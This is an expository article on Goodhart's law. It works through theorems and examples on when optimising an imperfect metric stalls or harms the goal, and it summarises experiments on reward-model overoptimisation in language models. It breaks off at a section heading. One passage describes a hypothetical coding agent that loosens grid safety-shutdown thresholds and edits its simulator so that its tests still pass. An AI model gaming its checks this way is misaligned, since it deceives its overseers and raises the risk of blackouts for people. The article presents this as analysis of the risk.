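Theorem 5 covers heavy tails and requires the error to be subexponential. This means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is very large by itself. Power laws and the log-normal distribution are both subexponential. If the goal's tail is also sufficiently lighter than the error's, the goal's expected value returns to its starting level.

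The proof divides candidates into four groups according to their goal value and shows that none of them can keep the average away from where it started:

- Extremely bad candidates are rare to begin with, and they need even more luck than everyone else.
- For ordinary candidates, the error's tail is so flat at the distances involved that all of them have nearly the same chance of passing, so their mix does not change.
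- Candidates who pass with a moderately high goal value and a moderately high error are rare, because two fairly unlikely things have to happen at once.
- Candidates good enough to pass almost without luck exist, but the goal's lighter tail makes them far rarer than ordinary candidates with enormous errors.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* points out that fewer than 1% of normal values that reach 4 standard deviations also reach 5. When both the goal and the error are normal, a high score is therefore very unlikely to come from an extreme value of just one of them, and most high scores combine a fair amount of both. With heavy tails, a high score tends to come almost entirely from the goal or almost entirely from the error, and even a modest difference between their tails determines which is more common.

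Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n selection with n up to 65,536. In most of their tests, the goal had twice the standard deviation of the error, which gives a correlation of about 0.89 between the metric and the goal. When the error was normal, the goal kept rising as n increased. In five of the six combinations they tried with log-normal or Student's t errors, the goal peaked at an n of around 100 to 1,000 and then declined. In the sixth, where the goal also had a fairly heavy tail, the peak came near the top of the range. They also tried a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite average, and selection never noticeably improved the goal.

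### When goal and error both follow power laws

When both tails follow power laws, "sufficiently lighter" means that large goal values become rarer than large errors fast enough to outweigh their greater value. This is stricter than one might expect. A candidate can reach a very high score by being lucky, with a very large error, or by being exceptional, with a very large goal value. Suppose each doubling in size makes errors 8 times rarer and goal values 32 times rarer. When the committee doubles the cut-off, exceptional candidates become 4 times rarer relative to lucky ones. Each is worth twice as much, so their contribution to the average halves. It halves again with each further doubling, and the expected goal falls back to its starting level.

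If each doubling instead makes goal values only 12 times rarer, errors still have the heavier tail, and exceptional candidates still become a smaller share of those who pass, by a factor of 1.5 for each doubling. But each exceptional candidate is worth twice as much, so their contribution to the expected goal grows by a third. The expected goal therefore rises without limit, even though almost everyone who passes is lucky.

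The dividing line for the goal is 16 times rarer, twice the figure for errors. The gains disappear only if the error's tail is heavier than the goal's by more than one power of the cut-off, t. Theorem 5 in Kwa and colleagues' paper includes the same condition, requiring the goal's tail to stay lighter than the error's even after the goal's tail is multiplied by t^p for some p greater than 1.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a different threshold. In their Theorem 5, the correlation among top scorers becomes negative as soon as the discrepancy has the heavier tail. Their proof establishes the negative sign only when the gap between the tails is more than one power. For smaller gaps, the theorem is too pessimistic, because the paper's own formulas give a positive correlation and an expected goal that keeps growing.

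When the goal has a heavier tail than the error, nearly all extreme scores come from extreme values of the goal. The correlation between score and goal among top scorers then approaches 1, so the metric tracks the goal more closely as pressure increases.

Even a large gap may produce the strong effect only under extreme selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the gap is 3.5 powers and the errors are small compared with the goal. The strong effect appears only when somebody keeps about one candidate in 4 million.

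The results for independent errors fit into one table:

| Goal | Discrepancy | Expected goal under extreme pressure | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a maximum | Normal | Approaches the maximum | Gui and colleagues |
| Has no maximum | Lighter than any exponential | Rises without limit | Kwa and colleagues, Theorem 6 |
| Uniform | Exponential | Levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang, Theorem 1 |
| Uniform | Power law | Returns to the starting level | El-Mhamdi and Hoang, Theorem 3 |
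| Tail lighter by more than one power | Subexponential | Returns to the starting level | Kwa and colleagues, Theorem 5 |
| Power law, lighter by less than one power | Power law | Rises without limit, but more slowly than the metric | Formulas behind El-Mhamdi and Hoang, Theorem 5 |
| Power law, heavier than the discrepancy | Power law | Rises in step with the metric | El-Mhamdi and Hoang, Theorem 5 |

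### Why independent errors cannot cause net harm

No row of the table ends below the starting level. This can be proved for every independent error, however heavy its tail.

A selection rule favours higher scores if raising a candidate's metric never lowers their chance of selection. For any such rule, q(g) is the chance that it selects a candidate with goal value g, averaged over the candidate's possible errors. This chance never falls as g rises. All candidates draw their errors from the same distribution, and for any given error, a candidate with a higher goal value gets a higher score, so their chance of selection is at least as high. Because this holds for every error, it also holds on average.

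Let a be the starting level, the average goal value of all candidates. For anyone above average, g − a is positive and q(g) is at least q(a). For anyone below average, g − a is negative and q(g) is at most q(a). In both cases

(g − a)(q(g) − q(a)) ≥ 0

Averaging this over all candidates removes the term with q(a), because g − a averages zero. That leaves

E[(G − a) q(G)] ≥ 0

Dividing by E[q(G)], the overall chance of selection, turns the left side into the expected goal of the selected candidates minus a. The expected goal of the selected candidates is therefore at least a, as claimed.

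The argument applies to cut-offs, best-of-n, and softer rules such as a lottery that gives higher scorers more tickets. Kwa and colleagues use the same reasoning in one step of their Theorem 6 to show that selection cannot make the candidates below some level worse on average.

The guarantee is about averages, so any single choice can still turn out badly. In the power-law example, a committee that pushed the cut-off high enough would in effect be choosing at random, and would have about a one in ten chance of picking a candidate whose goal value was below 0.1. The guarantee also leaves out the resources used in the search, unless the goal already includes them.

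The rule also has to favour higher scores across the whole range. Suppose most candidates have no error, but a few, picked at random, have an error of exactly 10. A committee rejects every score above 10.2 as a mistake and chooses the highest scorer who remains. If the pool is large, that person probably has a score between 10 and 10.2, and so a goal value below 0.2. Although the error is independent of the goal, the committee has done much worse than a random choice, because it removed the best of the candidates with large errors and chose from the worst of them.

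Maier and colleagues cite this line of work when they argue that strong optimisation of general-purpose AI plausibly leads, by default, to a goal that can fall without limit. Errors that are independent of the goal cannot produce that outcome under any rule that favours higher scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own example of unlimited loss needs errors with heavier tails among worse candidates. The claim about AI therefore needs evidence that errors in practice depend on the goal in a similar way, which the theorems for independent errors do not provide.

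## When does pushing a metric leave the goal worse than at the start?

Pushing a metric can lower the expected value of the goal below its starting level only if the metric's error depends on the goal. Sometimes the candidates that are worst on the goal have the most extreme errors. More often, what the metric measures competes for time or money with parts of the goal it leaves out.

### Errors that are largest where outcomes are worst

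Suppose that 99% of the papers a committee reviews are sound and 1% are fraudulent. Among the sound papers, errors become 16 times rarer each time their size doubles. Among the fraudulent papers, they become only 8 times rarer, because someone who invents results can invent spectacular ones. Suppose also that at some high cut-off both kinds are equally likely to pass, so 99% of the papers that pass are sound. Each doubling of the cut-off then doubles the ratio of fraudulent to sound papers among those that pass. After seven doublings the ratio is 128 to 99, and after ten more than nine-tenths of the papers that pass are fraudulent.

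El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the same idea in their Theorem 6, but with no limit on how bad a candidate can be. The goal is never above 0, its average is −1, and worse values are exponentially rarer. The density of large errors falls off as x^(−β), where

β = 4 + 1/(1 − g)

for a candidate with goal value g. The best candidates have β = 5, so doubling the size of an error makes it 16 times rarer. For very bad candidates β approaches 4, and the factor approaches 8. As the cut-off rises, the expected goal eventually falls below any level one cares to name.

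In this theorem, the metric's errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of the goal. The errors are therefore uncorrelated with the goal, and the correlation between metric and goal can be arbitrarily close to 1. The errors still depend on the goal, but only in the tails of their distribution.

The fall is extremely slow, though. Measure the cut-off m in units of the smallest positive error. By the weighting formula for selection, a candidate with goal value −h gets a weight of roughly

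e^(−h) × m^(−1/(1 + h))

in which the first factor favours ordinary candidates and the second favours bad ones. The product is largest at h = √(ln m) − 1, so the expected goal falls only about as fast as the square root of a logarithm. With m at a million, the expected goal would be somewhere between −3 and −4, and fewer than one candidate in 10¹⁸ would pass. The theorem proves that unlimited harm is possible, but its own example would never do much damage in practice. Tails that differ more sharply, as in the fraud example, would do it sooner.

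El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that errors may be largest for the worst candidates because a test may give only moderate scores to an algorithm whose real effects could be disastrous. Since ξ = M − G, any disaster that the test misses is a large positive discrepancy. They admit that this is speculative. The explanation is also incomplete, because selecting for high scores does net harm only if whatever raises the score also makes disaster more likely. If a speed test doesn't measure crashes, and fast programs crash no more often than slow ones, then choosing the fastest programs doesn't make crashes more common.

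### Does a lighter tail make the fall faster?

Majka and El-Mhamdi build that link in directly. In their model, the goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0. A candidate with goal value g has an error of at least x with probability

exp( −g ((x/η)^(b−1) − 1) )

where η is the smallest possible error and b sets the tail. Better candidates are less prone to large errors. If a candidate worth 1 has a one in a hundred chance of some large error, a candidate worth 2 has a one in ten thousand chance.

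They prove that the expected goal is approximately (η/m)^(b−1) at a high cut-off m, so it falls towards its minimum of 0 as m rises. A larger b means a lighter tail and makes this expression smaller. They conclude that the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter, which would reverse the lesson from independent errors.

But this conclusion depends on measuring pressure by the cut-off. Averaged over all candidates, the probability that the error is at least x is (η/x)^(b−1). At a very high cut-off, nearly every candidate who passes does so because of a large error, so the selected fraction α is also about (η/m)^(b−1). The expected goal is therefore about equal to α, however heavy the tail is, so keeping one candidate in N gives an expected goal of about 1/N.

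With η = 1, a cut-off of 30 and b = 3, about one candidate in 900 passes, and the expected goal is about 0.001. With b = 5, only one candidate in 810,000 passes, and the expected goal is below 0.00001. The lighter tail (b = 5) looks worse because the same cut-off lets through only 1/900 as many candidates.

At equal selection and moderate pressure, the lighter tail is far better, as the model's formulas show when one works them out for η = 1:

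| Candidates kept | Expected goal, heavier tail (b = 3) | Expected goal, lighter tail (b = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 |
| Top 10% | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Top 1% | 0.13 | 5.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.001 | 6.3 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.0001 | 4.2 |
| Top 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |

Keeping the top 1% already does net harm when the tail is heavier. With the lighter tail, the same cutoff raises the goal to more than five times its starting level, and the goal collapses only after selection becomes stricter than one in ten thousand.

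Majka and El-Mhamdi also consider a goal and discrepancy that are jointly normal and correlated with each other. In this case, more selection always raises the expected goal if the metric is positively correlated with the goal, and lowers it from the first step if the correlation is negative. Selection therefore cannot help at first and do harm later, and checking the correlation would reveal a harmful metric. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule out the negative case by requiring the goal to vary more than the discrepancy.

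Their finding that a negative covariance between goal and discrepancy improves the expected goal also depends on fixing the cut-off. Selecting a fixed share instead can reverse it. If the goal has a variance of 1 and the discrepancy a variance of 0.5, the top 1% by the metric average 2.18 on the goal with no covariance and 1.97 with a covariance of −0.3.

### Trade-offs when resources are limited

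In the cases so far, all the harm has come from large errors in the scores. *Constructing Goodhart*, by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes another way it can arise. A colleague had asked for a simple model in which optimising a nearly correct objective does worse than not optimising at all. Adding random error to the goal didn't produce such a model under a wide range of assumptions.

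Wentworth uses the old story of Soviet nail factories, which made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails because officials judged the factories by the number they made. The value of a factory's output depends on the number, size and strength of its nails. A manager can safely use the number of nails to decide how many machines to buy, because extra machines affect value only through that number. But the number is a bad guide to choosing moulds, because a mould's shape also affects the size of the nails, and a smaller mould produces more nails but worse ones.

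Harm also depends on the starting point. If somebody had picked the mould at random, it would be as likely to be too big as too small, and shrinking it might well improve both number and size. But real factories have already made most of the changes that improve one aspect of the product without making the others worse, because everyone agrees to them. That leaves the trade-offs that the sales and quality departments argue about. Economists call such a position Pareto-optimal, meaning that nothing can improve without something else getting worse.

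From there, raising the metric must damage something else. Raising it may still help overall for a while, for instance in a factory where perfectionists make too few nails. But if the manager keeps pushing for more nails, the factory will pass the best compromise between quantity and quality and move on to worse ones.

A reader signing as Miguel offered a small example in the comments. In a slightly amended form, the goal is x + y, the budget requires x² + y² to be at most 2, and only x is measurable. Inside the budget, raising x while leaving y alone always helps. At the edge of the budget, more x means less y:

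| x (the metric) | y | x + y (the goal) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.3 | 0.56 | 1.86 |
| 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

Pushing x from 0 to its maximum raises the goal from 1.41 to 2 and then returns it to 1.41, which is a loss of gains. If x starts at 0.5, the goal rises from 1.82 to 2 and then falls to 1.41, which is net harm. Every starting point on the edge with some x and some y leads to net harm, because the goal starts above 1.41 and always ends at 1.41. The last increases in x reduce y the most. At x = 1.4, y falls seven times as fast as x rises.

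In this example, the metric measures x without error and there is no heavy tail. The discrepancy is −y, which grows as the budget shifts away from y. Evidence that a metric has light-tailed errors therefore does not rule out this kind of harm.

Whether the goal ends up worse than at the start depends more on the starting point than on the metric. Suppose somebody draws points at random from the whole disc, including negative values, and keeps those with the highest x. Their average y is zero at every level of x, so the expected goal equals x and rises steadily from 0 to 1.41. Across the disc, x and x + y have a correlation of 0.71, the same as quality and citations in the earlier example. The metric, the goal and the final value of 1.41 are the same in both cases, and only the starting point differs.

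### Leaving things out of the metric

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general theorem about this kind of trade-off in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). They describe the world by a list of features, such as the quality and variety of a website's content. More of any feature is better, but each uses up resources and has a lowest possible value. The optimiser's metric covers only some of the features, and the optimiser increases that metric as far as resources allow.

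The first result is that if this process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a measured feature, and raise the metric, so the process would not have settled. This happens even to important features, as long as they are missing from the metric and use resources that a measured feature could use.

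The second result gives a condition under which this must be disastrous. For any level of utility, however low, changing the features far enough in any direction must either require more resources than are available or push utility below that level. This holds, for instance, when benefits and resource use each add up across features and each feature has diminishing returns on the resources put into it. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete metric eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall low enough. Without the condition, the guarantee fails for some metric.

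The paper illustrates this with a recommendation system that has four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. If the designers maximise revenue plus engagement, those two features end at 7.07 each and the other two at 0, for a utility of 14.1. The best possible utility is 20. A service that started with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6.4 each for diversity and well-being would fall from 18.8 to 14.1. In the paper's plots, utility finished below its starting level whichever two features the metric covered. The loss is limited in this example because the cap on the sum of squares keeps every feature between −10 and 10.

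The philosopher Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the condition in the second theorem is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm depends on how far the omitted features can fall. In Neth's example, the goal is again x + y, the metric is x, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20, with neither feature below 0. Pushing x as far as possible reduces y to 0 and leaves a total of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a slight gain for someone who started with 2 of each, a total of 4. The condition is too strong because it excludes any goal with a worst possible value, and a metric can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

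Neth instead proposes a condition about the starting point. It requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Together with the first theorem, this guarantees net harm in the long run. The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it gives people a question to ask about a real case. In the employment office, they would ask whether any number of interviews could make up for a complete lack of care in them. If not, and if the present interviews involve some care, pushing the number of interviews without limit will leave the office worse than it is now.

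None of these results shows how soon the harm begins. Neth points out that they describe only where the process ends, and that describing the route there requires further assumptions. They also assume the optimiser is free to strip resources from everything outside the metric. If somebody could hold the omitted features fixed, every gain in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's metric would be a real gain, much as buying machines did no harm in the nail factory.

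### Feedback and gaming

A metric can also go wrong because using it changes the people it concerns. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm and a user whose tastes drift towards what they have watched. At each of 100 steps, the algorithm shows an item, the user asks for something higher or lower on a one-dimensional scale, and the algorithm adjusts. The metric uses a user model that underestimates how habit-forming the content is, while the goal uses the correct value.

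Across 100,000 sampled versions of the algorithm, which differed only in how strongly they reacted to the user, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The highest goal score was 56,539. The version with the highest metric score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, less than 2% of the highest goal score.

This failure doesn't establish net harm, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang give no average goal score for the 100,000 versions. A version picked at random might have scored better or worse than 986. The scoring rule may also partly explain why the failure is so large. An exact match at a single step is worth 100,000 points, more than the best version earned in all 100 steps, so a few near-exact matches can decide a version's total. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the simulation is suggestive but not compelling evidence about real systems.

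In other cases, people respond to the metric deliberately. Manheim and Garrabrant sort failures by cause into four mechanisms, but the cause only partly determines whether the goal stops improving or gets worse.

"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" defines regressional Goodhart as selecting for noise along with the goal. It models the noise as normal and independent of the goal, which is the benign case. Noise with heavier tails can lead to worse results.

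Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches conditions in which the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. This can happen because the model was too simple. Suppose the goal is actually M − M²/20, but people have only seen values of M between 0 and 1, where the metric overstates the goal by at most 0.05. The goal peaks at 5 when M is 10, returns to 0 when M is 20, and falls to −15 when M is 30. It can also happen because of a change of regime. In one model of this, the goal equals M plus one constant below some threshold and M plus another constant above it. If the second constant is lower, the goal drops at the threshold and then rises again, so someone who stopped just past the threshold would see the drop but not the recovery.

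Causal Goodhart covers interventions that break the link between metric and goal. A teacher who alters pupils' marks raises the metric without teaching the pupils anything, which is a weak effect. Drilling pupils in general test-taking skills makes marks less informative, but Manheim and Garrabrant note that the pupils may still be better off than with no drilling. The drilling becomes harmful if it replaces lessons.

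In adversarial Goodhart, other people pursue their own aims. The usual example is a story from colonial India, which may not be true. In the story, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, people began breeding cobras to collect it, and the reward did net harm because there ended up being more cobras than before.

| Mechanism | Effects on the goal that it can produce |
|---|---|
| Regressional, independent errors | Benign case, weak effect or loss of gains |
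| Extremal | Any of them, including net harm |
| Causal | Weak effect if only the metric changes; loss of gains or net harm if the change damages the goal |
| Adversarial | Any of them, including net harm |

How much harm gaming a metric does therefore depends on what the gaming uses up and whether it also causes harm directly. Changing a number in a spreadsheet takes a moment and leaves the real work as it was. An interviewer who rushes through sixteen cases uses up the half hours that used to get people into jobs, as in the x + y example, with the working day as the fixed budget. A false confession causes harm directly, because the police may stop looking for the real burglar.

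### Very capable optimisers

If a metric omits something important, a weak optimiser may never find the option that exploits the omission. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that this kind of harm comes from competence. A robot acting at random will probably fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary objective might make the world uninhabitable for people.

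In one hypothetical case, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. There are fewer outages, but the risk of a huge blackout grows. The designers could forbid this trick once they had thought of it, but there may be far too many others to list.

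The formal argument asks how much information about people's preferences a reward function must contain to be safe. It makes several assumptions:

- The reward depends only on outcomes, and the designers fix it before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows the environment and finds the best available policy for that reward.
- How good an outcome is has nothing to do with whether the agent can bring it about.
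- Each outcome's true value is independent of every other's, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones.

A second theorem relaxes the last assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters that share a value.

Let V be the lowest acceptable performance, and let ε be roughly the performance of an agent that pursues an unrelated objective, both between 0 and 1. Let p be the highest chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one specific outcome, averaged over possible environments. Then a safe reward function needs at least

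(1/p) × [ V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε)) ]

bits of information. The factor in brackets is a KL divergence. It grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p is there because any particular good outcome will probably be out of reach, so the reward function has to identify a long list of alternatives.

Whether this is a lot of information depends on numbers nobody has measured. With V = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p = one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is less than the text developers use to train a language model. Marklund and colleagues reach an impractical total by supposing that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. That requires ε to be extremely small. It also assumes that we can learn little about one outcome from another, although people usually judge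 a new situation by its resemblance to familiar ones.

Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law, concerns weaker optimisation. However few bits the designers can supply, some reward function combined with some level of pressure does better than an uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. Together, the theorems imply that a goal can rise above its starting level under gentle pressure and fall far below it under extreme pressure. The third theorem shows only that a suitable reward function exists, so designers would still have to find it.

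### Why should the goal fall and not rise?

Nothing in M = G + ξ makes the goal fall. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, presses this objection in *The reverse Goodhart problem*. It is a tautology that maximising a metric will not raise the goal as much as maximising the goal itself would. It is not a tautology that the goal will eventually go down. For any goal G that falls under pressure on M, there is another possible goal

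G′ = 2M − G

that does the opposite. Where G and M agree, G′ agrees with them too. Where G lags behind the metric, G′ runs ahead of it by the same amount.

In the example with the circular budget, M is x and G is x + y, so G′ is x − y. Someone with goal G′ likes x and dislikes y. Pushing x along the edge from 0.5 to 1.41 benefits them at every step, raising G′ from −0.82 to 1.41, but the same push harms someone with goal G.

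Armstrong's earlier post *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent that knows its metric is imperfect but thinks each possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite. The errors cancel in expectation, so the agent's best choice is to maximise the metric as if it were correct. Knowing that a metric is only a proxy is therefore not by itself a reason to hold back. The agent also needs some reason to expect the errors to go in a particular direction.

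Wentworth's explanation is that a factory that has already made all the easy improvements can get worse in any respect the metric doesn't measure. The abstract of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* offers a geometric explanation for AI systems trained by reward. A broader explanation is that the world is already unusually good by human standards, so a large change made for unrelated reasons will probably make it worse.

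Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) develop this idea in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. Their earlier paper defined catastrophe partly by what a capable agent with an unrelated objective would achieve. They now call that definition problematic because it depends on facts about the environment that are far from obvious. The new definition measures performance against two values. The baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and the orthogonal value is that of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. Performance counts as more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value.

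They expect the baseline to be higher because people have spent a long time improving their surroundings and will keep doing so. Evolution has also fitted human needs to existing conditions, which is why people want about as much oxygen as the air contains. In Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks, a random arrangement of blocks would almost never include the city that a player had spent months building. It would almost never include a city the player hated, either, so losing what people have built is still far better than the worst possible outcome.

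In a small grid model with illustrative numbers, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. Slightly more than half of the difference comes from the good starting state. The rest comes from improvements people would have gone on to make, so by this standard an agent could do harm even if it left everything as it found it.

This also limits how reassuring independent errors can be. When errors are independent, the chosen candidate will be no worse on average than a random one from the pool, but the realistic alternative may be much better than a random candidate. Suppose a school has a head teacher worth 80 points, and potential applicants for the job average 50. The governors replace the head with whoever scores highest on a metric whose errors are independent but heavy-tailed. If they search widely enough, the expected value of the new head approaches 50, which is no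 better than picking an applicant at random and 30 points worse than keeping the old head.

By the same reasoning, disruptive change is much less worrying for things that nobody has carefully chosen or maintained. If a previous head was chosen by lottery, or a factory has been using a mould found in a cupboard, the change is about as likely to help as to hurt.

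## What happens when AI systems are optimised against imperfect scores?

AI researchers can test what happens as a metric is pushed harder, whereas an employment office cannot repeat the same week a thousand times with a slightly higher target each time. The researchers have a language model write thousands of answers to one question and score them all. From that single pool, they calculate the results of best-of-n, which selects the highest-scoring of n answers, for every n. A second, better score that plays no part in the selection can stand in for the goal. Its average at each n shows whether performance on the goal levels off, falls back or drops below its starting level as n increases.

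The second score is the weak point because it usually comes from another AI model, as human judgements are too expensive to collect at every level of optimisation pressure. If both models give long answers too high a score, pushing the metric will make answers longer and raise both scores, even if a human reader would think the answers were getting worse. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) instead uses repeated human ratings as the goal, but it covers only small amounts of optimisation.

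### A large model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments. All their models were versions of GPT-3, which is now old. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of the goal. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used its judgements to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as metrics. They then optimised against each metric using best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

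Under both methods, the goal rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and count the goal's starting level as zero. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gain = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d (a − b ln d)

where a sets how fast the goal improves at first and b how fast the metric's errors eat into the improvement. Each method and each reward model has its own a and b. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which is much better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

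The best-of-n formula peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the goal is back at its starting level when the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the peak came at 6 nats, which takes about 1,100 candidates, more than 90% of the peak gain would remain at 60,000 candidates, and all of it would be gone at about 70 billion. But if a worse metric peaked before 32 candidates, the formula would put the goal below its starting level by 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the goal is back at its starting level when the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

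Both formulas eventually fall below zero and keep falling, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the b term leads to an unbounded loss in the limit. They describe measuring only a rise and then a fall, so the prediction of net harm comes from extending the curves beyond their measurements.

As reward models got larger, b fell smoothly. In reinforcement learning, a hardly depended on the reward model's size, so a larger model mostly delayed and softened the fall. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on fewer did little better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference to the goal, but going over the same 2,000 four times had no effect on it.

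The goal peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters as for one with 6 billion, and the gap between metric and goal was almost the same too. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it started from a better position. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the metric on purpose.

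One of their tests came close to a pure weak effect. Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the system moves away from the original model. In this test, the penalty raised the metric at a given distance from the original model (measured by KL divergence) but did not improve performance on the goal. The researchers suspect this result depends on their training settings.

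They also give the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Candidates (n) | Winning answer | Metric | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

For a single question the goal score jumps around, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions. The last row also shows that the large reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the goal. The usual answer to the riddle is a sponge, but the model scored the pothole higher.

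### Why the goal fell

If the metric were the goal plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimising it harder would never damage the goal. Gao and colleagues prove a version of this and conclude that the damage they observe must come from a different kind of noise or a different mechanism. They think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and continues to do so even when extra length no longer helps.

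If so, a reward model retrained along the way on the new kinds of answer should do better. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula gives

k × (d/k) × (a − b ln(d/k)) = d (a − b ln d + b ln k)

so retraining adds b d ln k to the goal. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula and did not test it.

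Similar curves appear in direct alignment methods, which train the language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the goal. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The formula and the quadratic in d differ greatly in how fast the goal falls at high pressure, so these data are a poor guide to what happens there.

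### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their stand-in for the goal was a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The metrics came from models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, so best-of-n could go up to about 8 nats.

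The law comes from a simplified model in which the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Two separate limits apply to the gain. The first comes from the KL budget K, meaning how far the system may move from the original. By a standard inequality, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The best choice of t gives

gain ≤ σ √(2K)

The second comes from the data. C comparisons involve at most 2C different answers. If a fraction p of all answers are relevant to a given question, the data cover about 2pC relevant ones, and nothing is known about the rest. The best of 2pC normal values is about σ√(2 ln(2pC)) above average. Whichever limit is lower applies, so up to constants

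gain ≈ σ √( 2 × the smaller of K and ln(pC) )

The data limit therefore rises very slowly with more comparisons. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

It also gives a rule for the budget K, which should grow in step with ln(pC). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks a fall. For best-of-n, K is roughly ln n − 1, so twice as many comparisons would justify about twice as many candidates. This is only a rough guide, because the gain the paper proves achievable has √C in place of C, which would mean that doubling the candidates takes four times the comparisons. Because p is also unknown, the rule gives how fast the budget should grow but not where it should start.

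The experiments measured the best n for each metric and plotted the goal's peak against the number of comparisons. The square root of the logarithm of that number explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak when the training labels were clean, and about 95% to 96% when random noise had changed a third of them. The plain logarithm fit nearly as well as its square root, and for the smallest metric the statistical tests could not distinguish the two. A straight line and an ordinary square root fit far worse.

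The good fit is better evidence for the formula than for the reasoning behind it. In the simplified model, a comparison gives no information about answers outside the data. In the experiment, every test prompt was new, so every answer was outside the data, and the metrics worked only because they generalised. Aouad and colleagues use p as a rough stand-in for this generalisation. The goal's values were also not quite normally distributed in the four prompts they examined.

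The law describes the height of the peak but not what happens beyond it. The paper plots the goal against n for four amounts of data and refers to performance that can "plateau or degrade", but it gives no figure for any loss after the peak. The theory does not predict a fall either. Its ideal metric is the expected value of the goal given the comparisons. When a system chooses by such a metric, the expected goal always equals the expected metric, so pushing harder cannot lower one without lowering the other. For the goal to fall, the metric must therefore be wrong on average about the answers it ranks highest, not just based on too little data.

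The first limit applies to losses as well as gains, so the goal cannot fall by more than σ√(2K), or about 1.4σ times d. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, the goal eventually falls in proportion to d². If the goal's values are normally distributed among the original model's answers, the formula must therefore fail once d is large enough. The loss could still grow without limit, but more slowly than the formula implies.

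### Following the metric along a wall

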